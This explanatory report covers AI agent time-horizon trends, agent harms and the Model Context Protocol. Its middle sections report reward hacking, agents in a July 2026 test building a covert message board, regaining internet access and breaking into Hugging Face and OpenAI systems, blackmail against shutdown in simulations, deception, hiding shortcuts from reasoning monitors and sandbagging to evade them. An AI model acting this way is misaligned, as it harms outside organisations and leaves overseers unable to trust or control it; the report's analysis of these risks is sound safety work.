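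METR also treats the human times as exact, which is another weak point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included, which widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because tasks that people often fail are harder than the successful attempts' times suggest. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

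The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. The reason is simple for a consistent error. If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, then each horizon h becomes c × h, and

log₂(c × h) = log₂(c) + log₂(h)

Every point on the graph moves up or down by the same distance, so the slope stays the same. The slope would change only if the error grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler notes that this could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, the newest models' horizons would be too low, and real growth would be faster than the graph shows. Testing this requires data that METR has not released.

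Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI ability has a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. The flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's curve is a good example. The horizons can still be correct as measurements of task length, but Lewis's objection is a reason not to read the shape of the graph as the shape of AI progress.

Time horizons also depend on the tasks used to measure them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, describes its results as summaries for one benchmark that depend on the choice of human baseline. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

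### What agents finish at work

Even in software, work that passes automatic tests often isn't good enough to use. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the people who maintain the software rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests, mainly over code quality and project conventions. METR also found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of with an automatic scoring program.

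OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that, in OpenAI's figures on tasks its own researchers delegated over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

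OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated how often agents finish delegated tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by kind of work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

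Better models may not account for all of the improvement. The mix of tasks changed over the period, and researchers may have learned which jobs to hand over, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes. But OpenAI's September report also describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex work, and if the tasks within each band of hours became harder, the figures understate the progress.

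Epoch AI ran a more controlled trial on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. A manager would still have rejected work of that quality or sent it back for revision.

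Some of the failures would be hard to spot without close checking. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, much as in METR's update.

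In November, Epoch tried six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra …*). But Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once agents can do them keeps the average score down, so the score is a poor guide to how much of the work agents have taken over.

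### Whether benchmark forecasts overstate real ability

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses AI companies' figures to argue that forecasts from METR's graph are far too high. METR has not measured many recent models, so Naam estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Naam's estimates for 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models, and 41 times as long as the horizon Naam derived from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

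The gap is larger still for the best model available at a given date. For 1 September 2026, Naam's reconstruction of METR's trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

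A great deal depends on the choice of 80%. For a rough check, treat OpenAI's two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their middle lengths on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and it hardly grew. The 50% horizon more than doubled, at a rate of one doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. A curve drawn through two points is crude, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. Still, the pattern suggests that agents at OpenAI became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

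One reply to Naam could explain this pattern. Some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible, perhaps because the data is missing or the idea behind the experiment is wrong. METR removes broken tasks from its test, and people have completed most of the rest. Suppose the earlier agent, with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, works in a job where 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones (odds of 16 to 1), which it does only on tasks shorter than four minutes. Its 80% horizon therefore shrinks by a factor of four, while its 50% horizon falls only to 42 minutes. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

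On these assumptions, accounting for impossible tasks would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to about eightfold, which is still large. Nobody has published the share of delegated tasks that are impossible.

Another reply is that the Epoch index may be a poor way to estimate METR horizons. This seems a fair criticism of the exact ratios, because for the newest models Naam compares real work with an extrapolation into a range where METR considered its own measurements unreliable. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 33 to remove the gap entirely.

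Researchers also don't delegate a random sample of their work, and METR's tasks are cleaner than most real jobs. These differences in task selection explain the gap more than they refute it, because Naam's point is that people use results from clean tasks to forecast what agents will do on messy ones.

Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, by a measure that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure can't be converted into a time horizon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence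 that METR considered most informative.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months to close it. A lead that long seems unlikely, since Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are the top two models on Epoch's index. A smaller lead is quite possible, and Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing the data that would settle how large it is.

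### What the trend can predict

If the doubling time is D, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) over a time t. Small differences in D soon produce very different forecasts:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 10 times | 100 times |
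| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | 295 times |

Even if the trend doesn't change, a one-year forecast could still be off by a factor of two or three in either direction, because both the starting point and the growth rate are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could be about half or twice the central estimate, and METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days.

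Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated how fast agents would improve. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that very fast progress might have meant a horizon of eight hours by then. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR staff member in March 2026, concluded that agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. It also pointed to agents that had written a web browser or a compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, much longer than the agents' measured horizons implied.

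The hardest thing to predict is when the trend will change. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued early in 2026 that tenfold annual growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of developers' computation and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

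Extrapolations of the original trend suggest that agents will be able to complete month-long software tasks sometime between 2027 and 2031. The range is wider for work inside companies. If the gap Naam measured stayed at 33-fold, agents would reach a given task length at work about 18 months after reaching it on METR's test, or almost three years after if the doubling time went back to seven months. If the gap keeps growing, as Naam found it did in 2026, the delay will be longer.

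## How better planning widens the harm an agent can cause

Better planning lets an agent finish harmful tasks that a weaker agent would have failed partway through. It also helps an agent reach a permitted goal by a route that nobody intended. And if the agent takes up a goal that nobody wanted, it can pursue that goal for days. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did all three when they broke into another company's systems.

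### Harmful tasks that agents used to fail

Breaking into a computer network takes many steps, and a mistake at most of them ends the attempt. If there are 50 steps, the p^n formula gives a success rate of 8% for an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and 61% for one that gets each step right 99% of the time.

An 8% success rate is too low for filing tax returns, but it could be useful to an attacker. Someone who sends the agent against ten different networks has about a 57% chance of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent. Harmful uses that allow many tries therefore become practical earlier than ordinary work that has to be right the first time. However, a failed break-in can alert the defenders.

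OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives some idea of how skilled the models have become at hacking. In ExploitGym, one of the company's benchmarks, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Before July 2026, OpenAI's models had produced the correct answer at least once for 700 of the 898 tasks. This somewhat overstates their skill, since one success doesn't show that a model can solve a task reliably, and some of the answers may have come from cheating. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also lists finding software vulnerabilities among the kinds of work in which agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks.

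Better planning can cause harm even when nobody intends it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected. A weaker agent in the same faulty test would probably not have got into any real system.

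Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later discovered a fourth that this search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Such accidents seem to be rare, although many of those transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking. Attackers can also misuse agents deliberately, and some had already used Claude Code for espionage in 2025.

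### Unintended routes to a permitted goal

Most reward hacks are simple, such as looking up the answer on a public website. But OpenAI also describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package. It found a way to access the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent briefly considered whether this was allowed, then dismissed the question with "We just need solve. Fine."

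METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of the findings, also titled *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the agents cheated in 16% of their successes on hard tasks. If the same share held in ordinary use, about one in six difficult jobs that an agent appeared to finish would not give the customer what they wanted.

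The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw agents look for unintended routes while attacking a simulated network. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, such as trying to set up false identities online and to slip harmful code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both while trying to find a way into the network.

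The instructions were partly to blame. They named the networks the agents could attack but, as OpenAI notes, didn't explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. A person writing instructions rules out only the routes they think of, and an agent that is better at planning is more likely to find others.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency, especially on tasks that are too hard for the model. In DeepSeek's method, the model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all fail honestly. But if it cheats in one of the eight without being caught, that attempt's advantage (its reward relative to the group) is about 2.6. When two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of only about 1.7.

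OpenAI hasn't said that it uses this formula, but any method that rewards apparent success will have a similar effect. OpenAI found that, during one training run, agents increasingly probed their test environments for hidden files and grading code, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. The run contributed to the model behind most of the July incident. The agents also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, told Insurance Journal (*OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*, 2026) that this made the cheating more worrying, like a student cheating in every class instead of just one.

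### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, without the full safeguards it applies to its products. The agents were supposed to work on their ExploitGym tasks separately and without internet access. An unreleased research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol caused most of the trouble.

According to OpenAI, agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service in May, during training. One of the company's teams noticed some of this activity later that month, but the people who dealt with an outage of the service in early July didn't know how significant the activity was. Their repairs wiped the messages. By July 8, agents had set up a new message board and regained access to the internet.

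Agents that were stuck on their tasks then looked for solutions on other companies' systems. From July 11, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Other agents turned to OpenAI's own network and eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI discovered them after a security alert on July 19 and disclosed its involvement in the Hugging Face attack two days later. It found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

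The agents' main aim was to find the answers to the test. The 198 tasks (22% of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The agents most involved also used an extremely large amount of reasoning. They rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches as they went on.

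Much of this effort was unnecessary even for cheating, because most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag from material on the internet. But some had read a published description of the grading, under which agents also had to find the flag in the intended way. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to meet this condition, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check.

OpenAI locked away the research model and, according to its *Path to Astra*, paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. A larger training run stayed on hold until August 28. The company now requires automatic monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also changing what it rewards, so that a model can earn credit for recognising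 that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping.

### Unwanted goals

In principle, an agent that cheats on a test stops once it has its score. During the July incident, some agents instead stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. These agents divided the work, asked one another for help and sometimes got in one another's way.

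Nobody had given the agents this goal, and some picked it up from other agents. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on their shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Others read the same board and refused to take part, so the outcome was not inevitable, even for copies of a single model. But when many agents run at once, a few refusals aren't enough to prevent an attack.

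Before 2026, the best-known evidence of agents pursuing unwanted goals came from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. In one scenario, the agent learned from the emails that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The plan was short, but the agent had to connect facts from separate emails and use them to threaten the executive.

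The researchers designed the scenario to leave the agent few other options, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it wrote that the situation was real (55% of runs) than when it wrote that it was being tested (6.5%).

*Teaching Claude why* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models since Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmail anyone in this test. This is progress on the behaviour the test measures, but it is weaker evidence about other situations, partly because the test is now famous and a model may recognise it. Claude Mythos 5, which is newer than Haiku 4.5, still took most of the unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded.

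### What a model's written reasoning can reveal

In the July incident, the agents often wrote down what they were doing, including that it was probably unauthorised, so written reasoning looks like an excellent safeguard. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitors with hindsight, so they might do less well on a new kind of incident.

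Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as a safeguard. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought that the problem had more than halved.

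Training penalises an attempt that takes a shortcut and mentions it, but gives full reward to one that takes the same shortcut without mentioning it, so the model becomes more likely to leave its shortcuts unmentioned. Researchers at OpenAI had deliberately produced a similar result in 2025, and Google cites its own case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

To see how much this matters, suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its tasks, and a monitor notices every shortcut that the model mentions and raises no false alarms. When the reasoning looks clean, the chance that the model took a shortcut anyway is

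hidden = 0.1 × u / (0.9 + 0.1 × u)

where u is the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned. With u = 11.2%, the chance is 1.2%. With u = 36.4%, it is 3.9%. Clean reasoning is still reassuring in the second case, since the chance was 10% before anyone looked, but it leaves three times as much undetected. The monitor also has no way to measure u, because the shortcuts it would need to count are the ones it can't see. Someone has to check what the agent actually did.

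Anthropic, like Google, has exposed reasoning to this kind of pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, discusses a section on this problem and summarises the amount of exposure as "quite a lot".

Reasoning may also become harder to monitor as models improve. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that monitors were substantially worse at reading the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model had more control over what it wrote. In tests of whether it could evade monitoring, it sometimes did so by deliberately underperforming. These tests measured what the model could do under adversarial conditions, so they don't establish that it hides its reasoning in normal use.

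An openly written plan to break the rules is therefore good evidence of a problem. Not finding one is weaker evidence that the model is safe, and how weak depends on how the developer trained it.

### Which harms fall and which rise

Better planning also prevents harm. An agent that checks which database it is connected to is less likely to delete the wrong one. Duan and colleagues found that more capable agents repair more of their own errors. Such agents also ask for clarification more often on difficult tasks, which prevents some misunderstandings. For most people who use agents, mistakes are probably the most common kind of harm, so this is a large benefit.

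Newer models can also be harder to misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around its safety training) significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But anyone who gets through, by a jailbreak or by prompt injection, gains control of a more skilful agent. Whether harm from misuse falls depends on whether resistance improves faster than the damage from each successful attack grows.

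As agents get better at planning, they may misunderstand instructions less often but do more harm when they do. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. When a weak agent misreads its instructions, it tends to get stuck early and somebody notices, but a strong agent can build on the same misreading for hours and deliver something that looks finished.

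The abilities that reduce blunders also help an agent get past restrictions. An agent trained on whole tasks learns to try something else when it gets an error message. Users want this when a test fails. But a refused permission also reaches the agent as text from a tool, and an agent that is good at getting round broken software may be good at getting round refusals too. The model has to learn separately which obstacles to respect. OpenAI is trying to teach this with its new rewards for stopping.

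GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been better at planning than its predecessor but less restrained. OpenAI had intended to release it in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown a high level of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

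One model doesn't establish a trend, and OpenAI caught the problem before release and brought out a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's tests also suggest that an agent's circumstances can matter more than its planning ability. When the company reran ExploitGym with the scaffold and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

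Agents that plan better make fewer careless errors, at least for a given amount of work. But reward hacking on very hard tasks has become more elaborate, and the pursuit of unwanted goals, which researchers once had to stage, has now happened by accident. Developers can reduce both through training and monitoring, but an agent that can break into a network keeps that ability whatever its current instructions are.

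### How much safety depends on limited ability

Any long plan is hard to carry out because every step has to succeed, and a secret harmful plan also has to go unnoticed at every step. Suppose it needs five suspicious steps, and a monitor catches each one half the time. The agent gets through all five unnoticed only 3% of the time. If it learns to disguise its actions so that the monitor catches each step 10% of the time, it gets through 59% of the time.

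Agents don't seem to be good at evading monitoring yet. METR found that the models of early 2026 would find it very hard to defeat monitoring because their abilities were limited. In artificial scenarios, the monitors caught more than 80% of attempts, according to URIBurner. Anthropic relies on a similar argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), where the first claim in the misalignment section is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and could change suddenly as models grow.

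METR reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess matched Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

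The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The judgement also concerns catastrophe, so smaller incidents like the four break-ins during Anthropic's security tests do not contradict it.

If limited ability is the main protection against harm, that protection weakens as agents become able to complete longer tasks. Those limits are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR thought that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but METR's tests were no longer hard enough to set an upper bound on the model's abilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low for Anthropic's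 models as of mid-July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

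## How agents are connected to tools

An agent's action space depends on its tools, and a shared standard has made it much easier to add them.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent whether to pack an umbrella for New York. The scaffold puts the question and a description of every available tool into the prompt. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of the most widely used standard for agent tools, gives the example of a tool named get_weather. Its description contains the name, a sentence about what the tool does, and a schema listing the inputs it accepts. This tool needs one input, a location, written as a city name or zip code.

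The model decides from the description whether the tool would help. If so, it outputs the tool's name and the input, and the scaffold sends a request like this, shown without a few technical fields:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": { "location": "New York" }
  },
  "method": "tools/call"
}
```

The model supplied only "get_weather" and "New York". The rest of the message is there for the software. The id, for example, lets it match each result to its request. The program that provides the tool looks up the weather and returns a short text with the result, 72°F and partly cloudy. The scaffold adds this text to the prompt, and the model can then answer the question.

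According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives the code behind a tool, only the schema and the result. It therefore relies on whoever wrote the tool's description to be accurate. If a tool called "archive_email" actually deletes messages, the model can't know this before using it.

When a tool call fails, the result often includes the reason. In one of the specification's examples, a tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, and the error message includes the current date. The model can then correct the date and try again.

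Where a tool runs affects who can stop it. Most tools run in the agent developer's code, so the scaffold can check each request before carrying it out. Anthropic runs some others, such as web search, on its own servers. The developer usually sees those calls only after they have happened, so can't hold them for approval.

Tool descriptions also take up space in the prompt. At 200 tokens each, a hundred tools add 20,000 tokens before the user has asked anything. Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap*, from August 2026, says that models tend to choose tools less well as the list grows. The protocol's maintainers are working on a way for a service to offer a few tools at first and reveal others when they are needed in the conversation.

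### Why a shared standard matters

Without a standard, developers have to write a separate connector for each combination of agent product and service. Ten products and 200 services would need 10 × 200 = 2,000 connectors. With a standard, each product and each service needs one adapter, for a total of 10 + 200 = 210. Adding an eleventh product would take one more adapter with the standard, compared with 200 more connectors without it.

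Without a standard, developers would link only the most popular products to the most popular services rather than write all 2,000 connectors. A standard therefore probably matters less for the work it saves than for the connections that would otherwise never exist, such as one between a new agent and a small company's booking system. Once a service has an adapter, every agent that supports the standard can potentially use it.

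The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, has become that standard. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of software:

- The **host** is the application that the user runs, such as Claude Code. It keeps the conversation, passes tool descriptions and results to the model, and enforces permissions. In this report's terms, it contains the scaffold.
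- A **client** is a component of the host that communicates with exactly one server. A host connected to three servers has three clients.
- A **server** is a program that offers tools. It can run on the user's computer, for example to give access to files, or on the internet.

A server receives only what the host sends it. A weather server, for example, receives the name of the city but not the rest of the conversation. However, results from all servers go into the same prompt, so the model can read a file through one server and include its contents in a request to another. The host has to control such transfers because neither server has information about the other.

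Under the MCP specification, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and the application should show the inputs before sending them. The specification uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements, so an agent that acts without asking anyone can still comply.

### Who holds the credentials

An agent can read a company's files without the model ever seeing a password. For a server on the internet, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes roughly this procedure:

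1. The client sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it and tells the client which authorization server to use.
2. The client opens that authorization server in the user's browser, where the user approves certain permissions, such as reading files.
3. The authorization server gives the client an access token. This is a string that works as a temporary key, and it has nothing to do with the tokens a model reads.
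4. The client attaches the access token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is meant for it and covers the operation.

If the agent then tries to change a file, the server can refuse and name the missing permission, and the client can ask the user for it. If the server needs data from another service, it needs a separate credential and must not pass on the client's token. The client and the server may therefore both store credentials, and the security guidance in Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that attackers can steal them from either.

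Servers on the user's own computer usually work more simply, by reading a key from their environment, the settings a computer passes to a program when it starts. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) gives the official GitHub, Grafana and Stripe servers as examples. The user of Stripe's server included a secret key in the command that started it. The server holds the key, and the agent can do whatever the server's tools and the key's permissions allow. If the agent can also run commands on the same computer, it may be able to read the key.

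The browser procedure requires someone to be there to approve access. According to the MCP roadmap, more and more agents run in the cloud for users who aren't present, and MCP servers have no standard way yet to recognise these agents. The maintainers want to replace pasted keys and long-lived tokens with an identity for each agent, and to let an agent pass on only part of its authority to another. All authorization is still optional in MCP.

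### MCP in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all support MCP. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft endorsed the July 2026 specification in its announcement, and Microsoft credits the standard with letting its Foundry platform grow from dozens of integrations to thousands (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which hosts MCP, had 305 member organisations in October, less than a year after its launch.

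The July version mainly made it easier to run MCP servers for large numbers of users. In earlier versions, the client and server first exchanged messages to open a session, and the server had to keep a record of it. A company with many machines then had to make sure that each later request reached a machine with access to that session. Now each request contains everything needed to process it, so any machine can respond.

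If the server must remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, it gives the model an identifier to include in later calls. On a server without authorization, anyone with the identifier can use the basket, so the model is in effect holding a credential.

The July version also changed how a server can pause a call to ask the user a question. The server now returns the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask for confirmation before a query deletes data. This protection comes from the service rather than the agent's developer, but it works only if the host shows the question to a person.

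Use of MCP has grown quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP clients and servers, four times as many as at the start of the year. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August were 98 times their January level, which means they doubled about once a month. The foundation promotes MCP and gives only the ratio, so the January level may have been low, but tool calls are better evidence of use than downloads. At Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, agents now make almost 20% of interactive queries.

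The standard also influences how companies adopt agents. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito et al., 2026) analysed 138 conference talks by practitioners, using language models to extract the themes and people to review them. Mature MCP tooling was one of seven factors that affected whether companies added agents to their existing systems or built new ones, and it made adapting an existing system more attractive.

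### Narrow and general tools

A narrow tool gives an agent a fixed set of operations on one service, such as looking up the weather or sending cryptocurrency from a Coinbase account. A general tool lets the agent work in an open environment by running code, controlling a web browser or operating a computer.

To operate a computer, the model typically receives a screenshot and outputs a request to click at a certain point or type some text. The scaffold carries out the request and sends back a new screenshot. The loop is the same as for get_weather, but the agent can use almost any program that a person can use with a mouse and keyboard.

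Someone has to build a narrow tool for each service, and the service has to offer an interface for software. A general tool, such as a browser, avoids both requirements because it uses what the service already provides for people. An agent's browser sends a restaurant's website the same clicks and page requests as a customer's browser, so the restaurant doesn't have to support MCP or know that agents exist. An agent that can write and run code has similar flexibility, because it can build its own connector to any service with a public interface.

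Website owners can try to keep agents out, but Stein points out that agents are hard to distinguish from human users. Some researchers have therefore proposed giving agents IDs.

General tools also make permissions harder to set. A company that doesn't want its agent to send cryptocurrency can block a tool that does only that. But a browser's click tool is the same whether the agent is opening an article or confirming a payment, so a rule has to depend on what is on the page. If the user is logged in to a site, the agent may be able to do anything the user can do there.

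A general tool usually takes more steps than a narrow one, which gives the agent more chances to fail. Suppose a flight booking takes one call to a narrow tool or 20 clicks and entries in a browser, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. By the p^n formula, it succeeds 99% of the time with the narrow tool but only 82% of the time with the browser. Training can reduce this disadvantage. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own standard tools for entering commands, editing files, and controlling a desktop or browser. Claude uses these tools more reliably than equivalent ones with unfamiliar descriptions.

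### Stein's study of 177,436 public tools

The most detailed evidence on which tools people give to agents comes from Stein, who tracked public MCP servers from November 2024 to February 2026. Stein's main sources were Smithery, a large registry of MCP servers, and GitHub projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a user's mark of approval. Stein also checked two widely used lists to make sure that prominent servers were included. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed candidates that were not real servers or did not clearly describe their tools, which cut the set from 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

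Claude then classified each tool by its direct impact. Perception tools read or access data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Claude also labelled each server as narrow or general. Stein gives these examples:

| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency with Coinbase |
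| General | Search the internet | Check any website's accessibility | Operate a computer with mouse clicks |

Claude also matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which let Stein group the tools by field of work.

To check Claude's labels, 14 people with a master's degree or PhD in machine learning each classified 100 tools or servers without seeing Claude's answers. They agreed with Claude on 81% of the labels for direct impact and 78% for field of work. Only six of them rated generality, and they agreed with Claude on 72% of those labels.

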